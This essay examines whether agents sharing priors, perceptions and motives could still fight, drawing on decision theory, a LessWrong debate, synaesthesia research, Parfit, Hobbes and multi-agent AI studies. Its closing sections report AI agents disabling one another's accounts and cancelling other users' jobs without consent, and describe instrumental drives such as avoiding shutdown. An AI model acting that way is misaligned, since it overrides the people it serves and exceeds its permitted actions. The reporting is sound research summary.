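# Whether agents with identical motives could still fight: shared priors, shared perceptions and shared motives

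## What it means to share priors, perceptions and motives

Whether agents who want the same thing could still fight is a question in decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and game theory, which studies conflict and cooperation among several agents. People usually attribute fights to disagreements about the facts or conflicting aims. If nothing else can cause a fight, two agents who agreed on the facts and shared their aims would never have one. The hypothesis of convergence of values holds that sufficiently intelligent or informed agents come to want the same things. Whether agents with shared aims could still fight bears on the disputed claim that such advanced agents would have little reason for conflict.

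A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, argued that actions are "a product of priors, perceptions and motives", so two agents can share every perception and still want different things. The commenter added that "even with identical motives, agents could still fight" if something in those motives led them to. The comment was a reply to the philosopher David Pearce, who doubted that minds with perfect knowledge of each other's experiences could still disagree. It appears in the thread under the *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), an introduction to the theory of choice by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88.

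The writer was almost certainly Tim Tyler, whose username on the site was timtyler. Pearce calls his opponent Tim, and the comment includes a link titled "God's Utility Function according to Dawkins and Tyler", which matches Tyler's video *God's Utility Function*. An earlier comment in the exchange links to a newspaper article of 1 March 2013, so this comment was written on or after that date.

### A model of action

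Tyler's formula is close to the standard model in decision theory. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with, before a given piece of evidence. A perception is the evidence the agent receives, which turns its prior into its present beliefs. A motive is what the agent wants, written as a utility function: a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. The agent updates its prior on what it perceives, works out the expected utility of each action (the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) and takes the action with the highest. In symbols, for an action a, possible states of the world s and evidence e:

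EU(a) = Σ P(s | e) × u(a, s), where P(s | e) = P(e | s) × P(s) / P(e)

Here P(s) is the prior, e is the perception and u is the motive, which can be anything. In the same thread, for example, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described an agent that starts with a prior favouring simple hypotheses, updates on its sense data and then takes whatever action it expects to produce the most paperclips.

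Suppose Ana is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She starts with a 25% estimate of the chance of rain. Then she sees a dark cloud of a kind that appears on 90% of wet days and 30% of dry ones. Out of 400 days, 100 would be wet and 300 dry, and the cloud would appear on 90 of each. Seeing it therefore raises her estimate to 90 in 180, or 50%. She values a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, a walk with an umbrella at 7 in any weather, and getting soaked at 0. Before she saw the cloud, leaving the umbrella at home had an expected utility of 7.5, compared with 7 for taking it. Now leaving it has an expected utility of 5, so she takes it.

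Ben would do the same as Ana if he had the same prior, perception and scores, but if any one of the three differed, he might choose differently. If he has not looked out of the window, he still puts the chance of rain at 25% and leaves his umbrella at home. If he grew up in a desert and starts from 10%, seeing the same cloud raises his estimate only to 25%, and he again leaves the umbrella. If he shares Ana's prior and perception but minds a soaking so little that he scores it at 6, going without an umbrella is worth 8 to him, and he leaves it at home.

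Game theorists often rule out the desert case by assuming a common prior, which means that agents start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have since observed. On that assumption, Ana and Ben can disagree about the rain only if one of them has seen something the other has not. The assumption is stronger than it looks, because equally ignorant agents can have different priors. In an umbrella problem that the FAQ takes from a textbook by Peterson, a traveller who knows nothing about the weather at the destination might give every possibility the same probability. With two possibilities, rain and no rain, the chance of rain is a half. With three (heavy rain, moderate rain and none), it is two thirds. Someone who scores carrying an umbrella at 4, and otherwise agrees with Ana, would leave it behind on the first count, where going without is worth 5, and take it on the second,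 where going without is worth about 3.3.

Two agents have identical motives when they rank every outcome the same way, whoever gains by it, and, where there is risk, rank the gambles the same way too. The Ben who hardly minds a soaking ranks the outcomes in the same order as Ana: empty-handed and dry, then carrying the umbrella, then wet. They act differently because the gaps between their scores differ. Muehlhauser and crazy88 give a similar case with money. Someone with nothing might score a million dollars at 1,000 and three million at 1,500, and so prefer a sure million to an even chance of three million, which scores only 750. Someone who valued every dollar equally would take the gamble, though both prefer more money to less.

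### Three things "identical motives" could mean

The easiest reading of Tyler's sentence is that both agents enjoy fighting. Two people who prefer a brawl to any available alternative will have one, and no theory of conflict is needed to explain it. Tyler may have meant little more than this, since he specifies that the agents are motivated to fight. On this reading, his claim is true but not very interesting. Here, a fight occurs when agents harm, block or undo one another at some loss, even though an available outcome would be better for both. The two people who prefer to brawl have no better outcome available, so their brawl is closer to sport.

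Alternatively, each agent might want its own victory. Ana and Ben already had motives of this kind when their scores matched, since her scores were about Ana getting wet and his were about Ben getting wet. The difference did not show while each had an umbrella, but it would if they had to share one small umbrella in a downpour. Such motives are symmetric, meaning that the same words describe each agent's motive but refer to a different self.

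*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, draws the same distinction. Two agents who both want a prize that only one can win have symmetric objectives. Two teammates who can win a prize only together have identical preferences over outcomes, and only they are in what the survey calls a common-interest setting. One test is to ask both agents to compare "Ana dry, Ben soaked" with "Ben dry, Ana soaked". If they give the same answer, their motives may be identical. If each picks the outcome that favours itself, their motives are at best symmetric.

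Agents with symmetric motives may trade or fight, depending on what there is to divide. *We Are Less Wrong than E. T. Jaynes on Loss Functions*, a LessWrong discussion that Davis (2023) opened, includes an example of two selfish agents whose utility functions are the same word for word. One has two right shoes and the other has two left shoes. A second right shoe is worth little to someone with no left one, so they swap, and both are better off.

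In the hard case that remains, both agents want exactly the same outcome and still fight. Hammond and colleagues think two humans rarely share an objective this exactly, since even teammates who want to win may care who scores the winning point. Designers can more easily give several AI agents exactly the same goal.

The survey distinguishes miscoordination from conflict. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to reach it because they choose incompatible actions. Conflict occurs among agents whose goals partly differ, and it covers any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. By these definitions, agents with identical motives cannot be in conflict. The distinction is sensible, but using it here would settle Tyler's question by definition, and two allies who shoot at each other by mistake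 have surely fought. "Fight", as defined above, refers to what agents do to each other, whatever their motives.

The difference between identical and symmetric motives matters for the claim about converging values. If motives are identical, whatever is worse for one agent is worse for the other, so neither gains from a fight and any fight must have a cause other than their interests. If each agent wants itself to win, their motives are merely symmetric, and they could still have reason to fight even though their values had converged. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, but they make no such forecast for conflict, where more capable agents may produce worse outcomes.

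### What each expects of the other, and whether promises bind

Tyler's formula describes one agent facing the world. With two agents, each also has to guess what the other will do.

Now suppose Ana and Ben walk together, one umbrella is large enough for both, and their motives are identical in the strict sense. Both score the outcome for the pair at 10 if they are dry and carrying nothing, 7 if they have one umbrella between them, 4 if they have two, and 0 if they get soaked. They agree that the chance of rain is 50%. The best plan is for exactly one of them to bring an umbrella, which is worth 7. But they pack separately at home. If Ana thinks Ben will bring his with probability q, bringing hers is worth 7 − 3q and leaving it is worth 5 + 2q, so she leaves it whenever q is above 40%. Ben reasons the same way. If each is fairly confident that the other will bring an umbrella, neither does,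 and the expected score is 5. If each is doubtful, both bring one, and the score is 4.

Ben is part of Ana's world, so the formula covers her guess about him as one of her beliefs, but agreeing in beliefs does not solve their problem. Suppose both think that each of them brings an umbrella 40% of the time, and both are right. Neither can then do better by changing course alone. They share their beliefs, evidence and goal, but because they lack a plan, too often both bring an umbrella or neither does, and they average only 5.8.

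Ana and Ben could coordinate with a phone call. Hammond and colleagues point out that when agents have the same preferences, one of them can announce what it will do and the rest can go along with it, since the speaker has no reason to lie and the listeners have no reason to deviate. A standing convention would also work. A convention is one of several equally workable ways of acting that succeeds only if everyone follows the same one, such as "Ana brings it" or driving on the left. When agents follow different conventions, the result can be worse than if they all followed either one, as Hammond and colleagues found with language models trained on different countries' road rules.

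A forgotten umbrella is a failure to coordinate but not a fight, because neither friend got in the other's way. They would be fighting if Ana kept opening an awning and Ben kept closing it, even though each was trying to do what was best for both.

The phone call also gives Ana and Ben common knowledge of the plan, which a text message may not. Common knowledge means that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. If Ana texts that she will bring the umbrella and Ben reads the message, both know the plan. But if Ana suspects that Ben has not seen the message, she has to guess again at what he will do, and Ben has to wonder whether she suspects. If Ben replies, he has to wonder whether his reply arrived. Two people talking face to face usually have common knowledge at once. Motives can also fail to be common knowledge, and an agent unsure whether another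 shares its aims may arm itself against one that does.

The other omission is promises, which matter most when motives are symmetric. In the example of the single small umbrella, now with two wet days ahead, Ben could let Ana have it today in return for having it tomorrow. Both would prefer that to tearing it in a struggle. But Ana will still want to stay dry tomorrow, and if nothing makes her hand the umbrella over, Ben can foresee that she will keep it, so he grabs it today. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side will later have reason to break it. It arises even though neither person has misjudged the weather or the other. If the two had identical motives, Ana would hand over the umbrella whenever that was best for the pair, and they wouldn't need the promise.

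Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that are largely independent of the agents' exact incentives, including private information and weak commitment. Gaps in information, for instance, can cause miscoordination between agents with the same goal and conflict between agents with competing goals. We can therefore infer little about agents' motives from a fight unless we know what else they shared. The nine cases below differ in what the agents shared.

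| Case | Priors | Perceptions | Motives | What is left to fight over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two minds that feel each other's pain | Left open | Shared, feelings included | In dispute | Whether feeling another's pain changes what one wants |
| Two kings who both want Milan | Shared | Shared | Symmetric | A prize only one can hold |
| A declining power and a rising one | Shared | Shared | Symmetric | Promises that will not bind later |
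| Two duellists; two partners who judge a risk differently | Not shared | Shared | Symmetric for the duellists, identical for the partners | Who would win; whether the risk is worth taking |
| A householder and a burglar | Shared | Shared, except about each other's intentions | Both prefer that the burglar leave quietly | Fear that the other will shoot first |
| American jets and American helicopters | Largely shared | Not shared | Identical for practical purposes | Who is in the other aircraft |
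| Two utilitarians with two buttons; Wikipedia's bots | Shared by the utilitarians | Shared by the utilitarians | Identical for the utilitarians, similar for the bots | Which way of acting to follow |
| Teams of AI agents given the same goal | Often similar | Shared in part | Identical as assigned | Who does what |
| Superintelligences whose values have converged | Left open | Left open | Identical by hypothesis | Whatever converged values do not settle |

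## Two minds that feel each other's pain

Tyler was answering an argument that began with an example in Muehlhauser and crazy88's FAQ, which used Jane, a character who chooses a burger, to illustrate a rational agent. Pearce, who hopes that biotechnology will one day end involuntary suffering, objected that Jane was irrational because she had disregarded a cow's much stronger preference not to have its throat cut. His side of the exchange appears in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of his LessWrong comments.

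If Pearce is right, Tyler's three ingredients of action are not independent. Two agents who shared every perception, including each other's feelings, would come to share their motives too, and would have no conflicting aims to fight over.

### From accurate perception to agreement

Pearce starts from the premise that a rational agent must represent the world accurately, which few decision theorists would dispute. He adds that the world contains first-person facts as well as physical ones. Someone could know everything about a bat's brain and still not know what echolocation is like for the bat. Similarly, an agent that does not know what a terrified cow feels is ignorant of part of the world.

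Each of us directly feels only our own experiences, so the world seems to have us at its centre. Pearce calls this an illusion that natural selection favoured because it helped our ancestors spread their genes. Science describes a world without a centre, in which Jane's craving and the cow's terror have the same standing, and he thinks an ideal reasoner would act on whichever preference was stronger. He compares Jane with Jill, who is deciding whether to raid her savings. Jill cannot now feel the dread of poverty that she will feel as a pensioner, but that is a poor reason to ignore it, and Pearce thinks Jane has no better reason to ignore the cow's terror.

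Jane could reply that she doesn't need a reason. She may accept that the cow's preference is stronger and not care. To rule this out, Pearce claims that fully grasping agony means being moved by it, because being disturbing is part of what agony is. On this view, an agent that remains undisturbed has represented something else. He wrote that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it".

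On these premises, two fully informed agents would each feel all of the other's pain as well as their own. Both would want all of it to stop, starting with the worst. Pearce compared a disagreement between them to a fist fight between two mirror-touch synaesthetes, people who feel on their own bodies the touch they see on someone else's. Each fighter would feel the punches he landed on the other.

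Pearce limits the claim to what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence, a mind that understands felt experience as well as physics. He accepts that a narrower machine intelligence might turn cows and humans into paperclips without understanding what it was doing to them. He also does not promise that a full-spectrum mind would side with humans. He conceded that if a shortage of paperclips caused an AI anguish far beyond any human despair, the AI would be entitled to put its own anguish first.

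### Knowing without caring

Yudkowsky answered with the example of his paperclip maximiser. If it needs to know why you suffer in order to manipulate you, it will find out, and it may predict your behaviour better than you can. But it uses that knowledge only to work out which action will produce the most paperclips. In Tyler's formula, your suffering affects the agent's beliefs but not its motive. Yudkowsky thought Jane made no factual mistake either, because she can want a burger without believing that she is special. Tyler had made much the same point earlier in the thread, saying that egoists know other people have minds but care more about themselves.

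Pearce could respond that a paperclip maximiser has only a description of pain. A commenter called Kyre countered that response by imagining "Cow Satan", a being that has lived through a simulated slaughter and studied the subject for centuries. Cow Satan understands a cow's wish to live more fully than any cow does, but gives that wish zero weight.

Pearce replied that Cow Satan is impossible because its description contradicts itself. A being that represented the cow's terror as if it were its own could no more ignore that terror than its own. He also rejected apparent counterexamples among humans. A psychopath may predict other people expertly and know that they suffer, but does not represent their suffering from the inside. A person who enjoys watching a victim panic misrepresents the panic, because the onlooker's brain releases opioids that add a pleasant tone missing from the victim's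 experience.

He also compared a paperclip maximiser to an inventor working on a perpetual motion machine. The inventor might be capable of understanding the second law of thermodynamics, but would stop work on actually understanding it. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser that truly grasped agony would stop making paperclips.

The analogy is weaker than it looks. The inventor wants a working machine, and stops on learning that the second law rules one out. A paperclip maximiser does not learn from agony that its factories will fail. Unbearable pain might well incapacitate it, as a severe migraine might incapacitate Jane on her way to the burger bar, but the pain would not change what either of them wants.

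Pearce's treatment of the human cases has a different problem. If indifference always proves a failure to understand, no indifferent agent can count as evidence against him. He may still be right, but his claim then depends on what he means by "understand". Yudkowsky could accept that definition and still hold that a paperclip maximiser, which would lack understanding in Pearce's sense, would go on making paperclips.

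Yudkowsky, who held a similar view until 2003, also tried to explain why Pearce's view is tempting. In his account, a happy mind contains data that drive it to seek more happiness, and from the inside that drive seems to be a property of happiness itself. When people imagine another mind with the same data, they also imagine it with their own machinery for acting on the data, so they conclude that it would feel the same drive.

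Pearce objected that happiness and drive can occur separately. He described how drugs that act on different brain systems can produce pleasure without wanting, or wanting without pleasure. Heroin, for example, reportedly produces bliss without desire. This is a fair objection to equating happiness with motivation, but it also weakens Pearce's own argument. If a mind can feel bliss without wanting anything, perhaps another could feel agony without wanting it to end, and such a mind could know the cow's terror in full and do nothing. Agony may differ from bliss in this respect, but Pearce needs to show why.

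### Whether any knowledge motivates by itself

The dispute is about whether knowing something could move an agent to act regardless of what it wanted beforehand. The Humean view, named after the philosopher David Hume, is that it could not. On this view, beliefs and desires have different roles, and the belief that there is water on the table moves only someone who wants a drink or something else that water would help with. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser is a Humean agent in this sense.

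Motivational internalists think that some judgements carry motivation with them. On the usual version, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to help is at least slightly inclined to do so. Externalists think a person can make the same judgement and feel no pull at all. One commenter in the thread, a self-described externalist about morality, recalled burning ants with a magnifying glass, knowing that they suffered and enjoying it partly for that reason. Pearce answered that the commenter had not adequately represented what the ants were going through.

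Internalism alone would not establish Pearce's conclusion. A stronger inclination to eat can outweigh a slight inclination to help, and an inclination that comes from one's own judgement need not match anybody else's. Loeb (1995), who criticises theories that define a person's good as whatever that person would want with full information, notes that they typically include a version of internalism. These theories tie each person's good to what could motivate that person, so two people could both have full information and still want different things.

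Philosophers who connect desire with feeling support Pearce more. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, argues that desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when you imagine it. If so, a paperclip-making machine that couldn't feel pleasure would have no desires, which fits Pearce's suspicion that nothing can matter to a mind that can't feel pleasure or pain. But the theory leaves open what each mind enjoys imagining, so Cow Satan might feel nothing when imagining the cow's escape.

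A Humean can even accept what Pearce says about agony. If nobody can be in agony without wanting it to stop, then an agent that comes to know the cow's agony by undergoing it also acquires a new desire, and that desire moves the agent to act. In Tyler's formula, Pearce has counted a motive as part of a perception. Whether two agents can share all their perceptions without sharing motives would then depend on whether "perceptions" includes undergoing each other's pain.

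A commenter whom Pearce addressed as Rob separated two questions. The first is whether anyone can feel anguish without wanting it to end. The second is whether an agent must undergo an experience to know all about it, or could represent the experience in some other way, perhaps inside a sealed-off part of itself. Pearce's argument requires that nobody can feel anguish without wanting it to end, and that knowing all about an experience requires undergoing it. It also requires a reason for Jane to help the cow, which neither claim provides. If Jane feels a copy of the cow's terror, she will want the copy to stop, but she could stop it by taking a sedative instead of saving the cow.

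The need to undergo the experience is the hardest of these to defend if the aim is to show that intelligence leads to agreement. An agent can plan and win conflicts using accurate predictions alone. It may miss something important if it never feels what it predicts, but it has no evident reason to seek the feeling. If Pearce is right about how the feeling would change its goals, it has a reason to avoid it.

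### Testing the comparison

Mirror-touch synaesthetes exist, so researchers can check how they behave. The systematic review *Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch* also describes mirror-pain synaesthesia, a similar condition in which watching an injury brings on pain. Some people have had one of these conditions since childhood, and others acquire it after a trauma. The estimated prevalence of mirror-touch in a student sample was 1.6%.

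Researchers have two main, compatible explanations for mirror-touch synaesthesia. Brain regions that represent touch respond to other people's sensations in almost everyone, and in synaesthetes the response may be strong enough to become conscious. Synaesthetes may also have trouble telling their own experiences from other people's. *Mechanisms of self-other representations and vicarious experiences of touch in mirror-touch synesthesia* describes evidence for the second explanation. Most people come to see a stranger's face as more like their own if they watch someone touch it while feeling a matching touch on their own face. Just watching the touch can change how synaesthetes represent themselves.

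To confirm mirror-sensory synaesthesia, researchers touch a volunteer on one cheek, both or neither while the volunteer watches a video of touch, and then ask where the real touch was. In *Differential Prosocial Behaviour Without Altered Physical Responses in Mirror Sensory Synesthesia*, Ioumpa found that synaesthetes made more errors than other people when the video and the real touch did not match. They had information about the other person's sensation, but they sometimes lost track of whose sensation it was. This makes them an awkward model for Pearce's ideal reasoner, whose representation of the world is supposed to be accurate and would therefore include whose sensation is whose.

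The evidence on empathy is mixed. In 2007 the psychologists Banissy and Ward gave ten mirror-touch synaesthetes the Empathy Quotient, a questionnaire about how people respond to others. Their overall scores were no different from a comparison group's, but they scored higher on emotional reactivity, averaging 17.2 against 13.56. *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy* (Baron-Cohen, Robson and colleagues, 2016) compared 46 people who reported mirror-touch with 46 who had no synaesthesia. The 40 synaesthetes who completed the questionnaire averaged 12.55 on emotional reactivity, against 13.98 for the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. They also scored lower on social skills, by a little over half a standard deviation, and were no better at reading emotions from photographs of faces or eyes.

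The two studies chose their synaesthetes differently, which may account for some of the disagreement. Banissy and Ward's volunteers showed the expected effect in a test of reaction times, whereas Baron-Cohen and colleagues relied largely on self-report. Baron-Cohen's team also recruited partly through a website for autism research, and 30% of the mirror-touch synaesthetes they counted reported an autism diagnosis. They left those people out of the comparison above, but recruiting through the website may still have affected who took part.

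Generosity is closer to the evidence Pearce needs, because it is a behaviour. In *Enhanced self-reported affect and prosocial behaviour*, Ioumpa, Graham and colleagues (2019) had synaesthetes and non-synaesthetes play a dictator game, in which a player divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. Synaesthetes gave more. Ioumpa calls the difference large in her earlier account of the research, which had 18 people in each group. The players were alone, did not know who the stranger was, and dropped their donation into a box so that nobody would learn what they gave.

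That design rules out showing off, but it also gave the synaesthetes no one's pain to feel, so their generosity did not come from a sensation copied from the recipient. Perhaps years of feeling other people's pain had made them kinder. Recruitment may also explain the difference, since the synaesthetes came through synaesthesia associations and the media, while many of the comparison group came from a university's pool of volunteers.

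In a later experiment, reported in *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes*, Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues (2024) showed volunteers videos of a woman receiving electric shocks or being slapped on the hand with a belt. The volunteers believed they were watching another participant live. In each of 60 trials they saw one painful event, received six credits, and could give up any number of them. Each credit they gave up weakened the next event by one point on a ten-point scale. The 13 women who said they felt other people's pain in everyday life gave up an average of 3.32 credits, compared with 1.94 among the 18 who did not. The gap was 1.72 standard deviations when the woman's face showed the pain and 1.43 when her hand did, both above the 0.8 that researchers usually call large.

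The first event averaged 4 on the scale, where 1 was just a touch. If the next event would otherwise have been as strong, the synaesthetes typically paid about enough to remove the pain, while the others paid too little to remove all of it. The synaesthetes also increased their giving more sharply when the pain was worse. Pearce would expect people to behave this way if they felt a stranger's pain as their own.

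Several features of the study make the size of the effect uncertain. Ioumpa and colleagues asked about everyday mirror-pain only after the task, when a woman who had just given generously might have been more likely to say yes. When they sorted the volunteers with a detailed questionnaire instead, the gap fell to about 0.7 standard deviations, and the evidence for it was much weaker. Seven of the original 32 volunteers had also taken part in the 2019 study as synaesthetes, so the two results are not fully independent. Brain scans gave only partial support. In synaesthetes, activity in a region that processes bodily sensation tracked their giving more closely when they watched the hand, but a broader brain pattern associated with feeling one's own pain did not clearly do so. Helping also cost the volunteers little, because they received only a tenth of the money they kept, or ten cents per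 credit.

*Atypical emotion sharing in individuals with mirror sensory synaesthesia* complicates the picture further.

In that 2024 study, synaesthetes watched videos of other people and matched the emotions they saw more closely than a comparison group did, yet they showed fewer signs of wanting to help. The study attributes this to difficulty in separating self from other. A person overwhelmed by someone else's distress may attend to their own discomfort first, as in the example of Jane's sedative.

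We would learn little about Pearce's premise even from a large, well-replicated effect. The volunteers were humans, who already want their own pain to stop. If they feel a copy of someone else's, that want gives them a reason to help. Pearce's claim is about every possible mind, including minds with no such want, so no sample of humans can establish it. Pearce could also answer an apparent counterexample, such as a callous mirror-pain synaesthete, by saying that the copy was incomplete. None of these experiments made synaesthetes choose between a stranger's pain and equal pain of their own, which is the choice that matters in a fight.

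### When only one can be spared

Suppose Ana and Ben have each injured a hand, the injuries hurt equally, and each of them feels both pains. They have one dose of anaesthetic. If the dose numbs a hand, they have no cause to quarrel, because whichever hand they treat, both lose one pain and keep the other. If Ben's hand hurt twice as much as Ana's, both would want to treat his. In this case shared feeling has the effect Pearce claims.

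Now suppose the dose is a pill that stops whoever swallows it from feeling any pain, including the other's. If Ana takes it, Ben still feels his own pain, and if Ben takes it, Ana still feels hers. They know and feel exactly the same things until one of them swallows the pill, but both know that it will end the sharing. If each cares about pain wherever it occurs, they can toss a coin. If each cares most about the pain they will feel themselves, both will try to take the pill.

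Pearce would say that a superintelligence would not reach for the pill, because it would have given up the idea that it is a separate self whose future pain matters more than anyone else's. He may be right, but that conclusion depends on an argument about personal identity, since Ana can feel everything Ben feels and still want the pill for herself.

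## Two kings who both want Milan

Ana and Ben could feel all of each other's pain and still both reach for the pill, because each wanted relief for a different self. An old joke about two monarchs illustrates the same point. Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V both wanted Milan, and they went to war over it. The philosopher Immanuel Kant quotes a pledge attributed to Francis in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788): "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". Both men could sincerely say "I want Milan", but "I" would refer to a different man in each case.

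Kant argued that people who all desire happiness desire different things, because each wants his own welfare. One person's welfare fits with other people's only by accident, so a law requiring everyone to pursue his own would produce the opposite of harmony. Kant was answering writers who thought the desire for happiness could serve as a universal moral law because everyone has it. Even if all rational beings took pleasure in the same things and agreed on how to get them, he thought, their agreement would be a matter of chance and could not amount to a law.

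In the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) titled *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, Thomas Hobbes argued that two men become enemies if they "desire the same thing, which nevertheless they cannot both enjoy." He traced the danger to how alike they are. Even the weakest man can kill the strongest by plotting or finding allies, so each has about as much hope of winning as the other. If one were plainly outmatched, he might give up without a struggle.

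Suppose each king scores 1 if he holds Milan himself and 0 otherwise.

| Who holds Milan | Francis's score | Charles's score |
|---|---|---|
| Francis | 1 | 0 |
| Charles | 0 | 1 |
| Someone else | 0 | 0 |

Now replace the kings with two servants of one ruling house. Each scores 1 if the house holds Milan, whichever of them governs it.

| Who holds Milan | First servant's score | Second servant's score |
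|---|---|---|
| The first servant, for the house | 1 | 1 |
| The second servant, for the house | 1 | 1 |
| Someone else | 0 | 0 |

The servants have identical motives because they give every outcome the same score, while the kings' motives are only symmetric because each wants Milan for himself. Even if the kings started from the same prior, read the same dispatches and agreed on the strength of both armies, Francis would still give a score of 0 to the outcome that Charles scores 1. That gives them something to fight over, but it does not explain why rivals fight instead of dividing the prize, even though war harms both of them.

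### Parents who save two children instead of six

Philosophers call the kings' aims agent-relative and the servants' aim agent-neutral. They have drawn this distinction in several incompatible ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for action* (2011). In a simple version from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit calls a theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. The aim "that children do not starve" is agent-neutral, and "that my children do not starve" is agent-relative.

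As the second example shows, an agent-relative aim need not be selfish. Most people believe they have special duties to their own children, friends, patients or fellow citizens. Parfit showed that when everyone carries out such duties perfectly, the people the duties are meant to benefit can all end up worse off.

In his most extreme example, two strangers, here called Ana and Ben, each have four children in mortal danger. They cannot communicate, and each can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. The table shows how many of each parent's children survive if Ana and Ben never try to save the same child.

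| | Ben saves one of his own | Ben saves three of Ana's |
|---|---|---|
| Ana saves one of her own | Ana's 1, Ben's 1 | Ana's 4, Ben's 0 |
| Ana saves three of Ben's | Ana's 0, Ben's 4 | Ana's 3, Ben's 3 |

Ana keeps one more of her children by saving her own, whatever Ben does. If he saves one of his, she keeps one child instead of none, and if he saves three of hers, she keeps four instead of three. The same is true for Ben, so both save their own. Two children survive instead of six, and each parent loses three instead of one.

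Both parents have the facts right and have done their duty as they understand it. Parfit calls such a moral theory directly collectively self-defeating, because when everyone follows it successfully, everyone achieves their own aims less well than if nobody had. He does not have to assume that the total number of survivors matters, because the outcome is worse for both Ana and Ben in terms of their own children's survival.

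If both parents instead cared equally about all eight children, each would save three, because that rescues two more children than saving one, whatever the other parent does. Parfit concludes that a theory that gives everyone common aims cannot produce this kind of dilemma. Agents with a common aim can still fail to coordinate, as Ana and Ben did with their umbrellas, but no agent can better serve that aim by making the joint result worse.

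His dilemmas also require that each person's success depend partly on what others do, and that no one's choice affect anyone else's choice. A binding agreement would remove the second condition. If Ana could promise to save Ben's children on condition that he saved hers, and both knew the promise would hold, all six would live.

Parfit thought that the parents should ideally both save three, and that ordinary morality should be revised accordingly. But he did not want people to stop loving their own children more than strangers'. A loving parent may find it impossible to let their own child die to save three others, but he thought the world was still better on the whole with such love in it. An agent can therefore understand the dilemma completely and still have good reason to keep the motives that cause it. Governments, by contrast, he thought should be able to stop favouring their own citizens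 when this would be better for the citizens of every country.

### Wanting the same means

The parents do not get in each other's way, but they would if every rescue needed a boat and there was only one at the quay. Each would then have a reason to take the boat before the other did, even though neither cares about boats for their own sake.

Hobbes thought that power was like the boat, in that people who want quite different lives end up wanting the same thing. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others would happily live within modest bounds, but they would not survive for long if they only defended what they had, so they have to build up power too. Each person's gain in power is then a threat to the rest.

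Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI call the general pattern instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals tend to adopt the same intermediate goals, such as gaining money, energy and computing power or avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. This can make conflict more likely, even though the agents' final goals remain different. If one machine wants to make paperclips and another wants to make staples, both will want steel, and neither can use a tonne that the other has already used. Each will want more of the steel if it pursues its goal more single-mindedly.

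Agents who want the same thing as a means to their goals have no reason to fight over it if there is enough for both, or if they can share it without loss, as they can share a map. The same is true if their final goals are identical and each knows it. For example, two machines that want as many paperclips as possible to exist, whoever makes them, have no reason to compete for steel. If one wastes less steel, the other should hand over its share.

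Whether two machines with the same motive would fight depends on what exactly each one wants. Parfit distinguishes aims about what happens, such as "that my children do not starve", from aims about what the agent does, such as "that I care for my children". Two machines told to "make as many paperclips as you can" might each want there to be more paperclips, or each want to have made more itself. A designer running only one machine would see no difference. If two machines shared one supply of steel, they would cooperate under the first reading but compete for the steel under the second.

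### Copies that serve different users

Copies of an AI model are more alike than any two kings, because they start with the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. They therefore begin with much the same knowledge and habits. But their instructions may differ, and even an identically worded instruction, such as "do your best for your user", can refer to a different user for each copy. Parfit described this situation using two lawyers who each put their own client first, which can leave both clients worse off than if neither lawyer had done so.

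In an experiment for Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of one Claude model worked on the same software. The researchers asked each copy to translate it into a different programming language and did not tell it about the others. According to the news report *When AI Agents Clash*, the agents took one another's interference for deliberate obstruction and escalated, for instance by disabling each other's accounts. The copies had the same weights but incompatible tasks. They also misread one another's intentions, so their motives were only part of the cause.

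In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a milder conflict, in which users' requests competed for a shared resource but left room for compromise. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and ran them with up to five models. In a team, each user had a separate agent. These agents were all copies of one model and could message one another. For comparison, a single coordinator agent, running the same model, served all the users at once.

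In one scenario, four researchers have jobs waiting to run overnight on a shared computing cluster. The jobs need 288 million tokens (units of text a language model produces), but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs will decide whether a product launches on Monday. Viktor wants 10 runs for a paper, though the later ones add less than the first few. Omar's 40 jobs are routine checks, and Rosa admits her job can wait until Friday. The budget would cover all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's. A coordinator can read all four requests and see roughly what to cut, but Omar's agent starts with only Omar's request.

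Separate agents did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. The table gives the scores for the two Claude models, with the team's score before the coordinator's.

| Setting | What the score measures | Opus 5: team, coordinator | Sonnet 5: team, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, 25 scenarios | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30%, 64% | 12%, 32% |
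| Software release, 3 scenarios | Value of code merged before the deadline, as a share of the best possible | 81%, 92% | 78%, 93% |
| Clinic, 24 scenarios | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patients rebooked | 70.5%, 84.3% | 65.3%, 74.2% |

In the remaining 25 scenarios, personal assistants arranged a group's meals and trips. The coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the team did. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made an edit that went against that request.

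On the computing cluster, any agent could cancel any job. Paliskara and colleagues counted how often agents killed or scaled down another user's job without consent. Opus 5 never did this, Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times per run, and the two GPT-5.6 models and Qwen3.8-max did it between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 also judged whether there had been consent, including in its own teams' runs, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.

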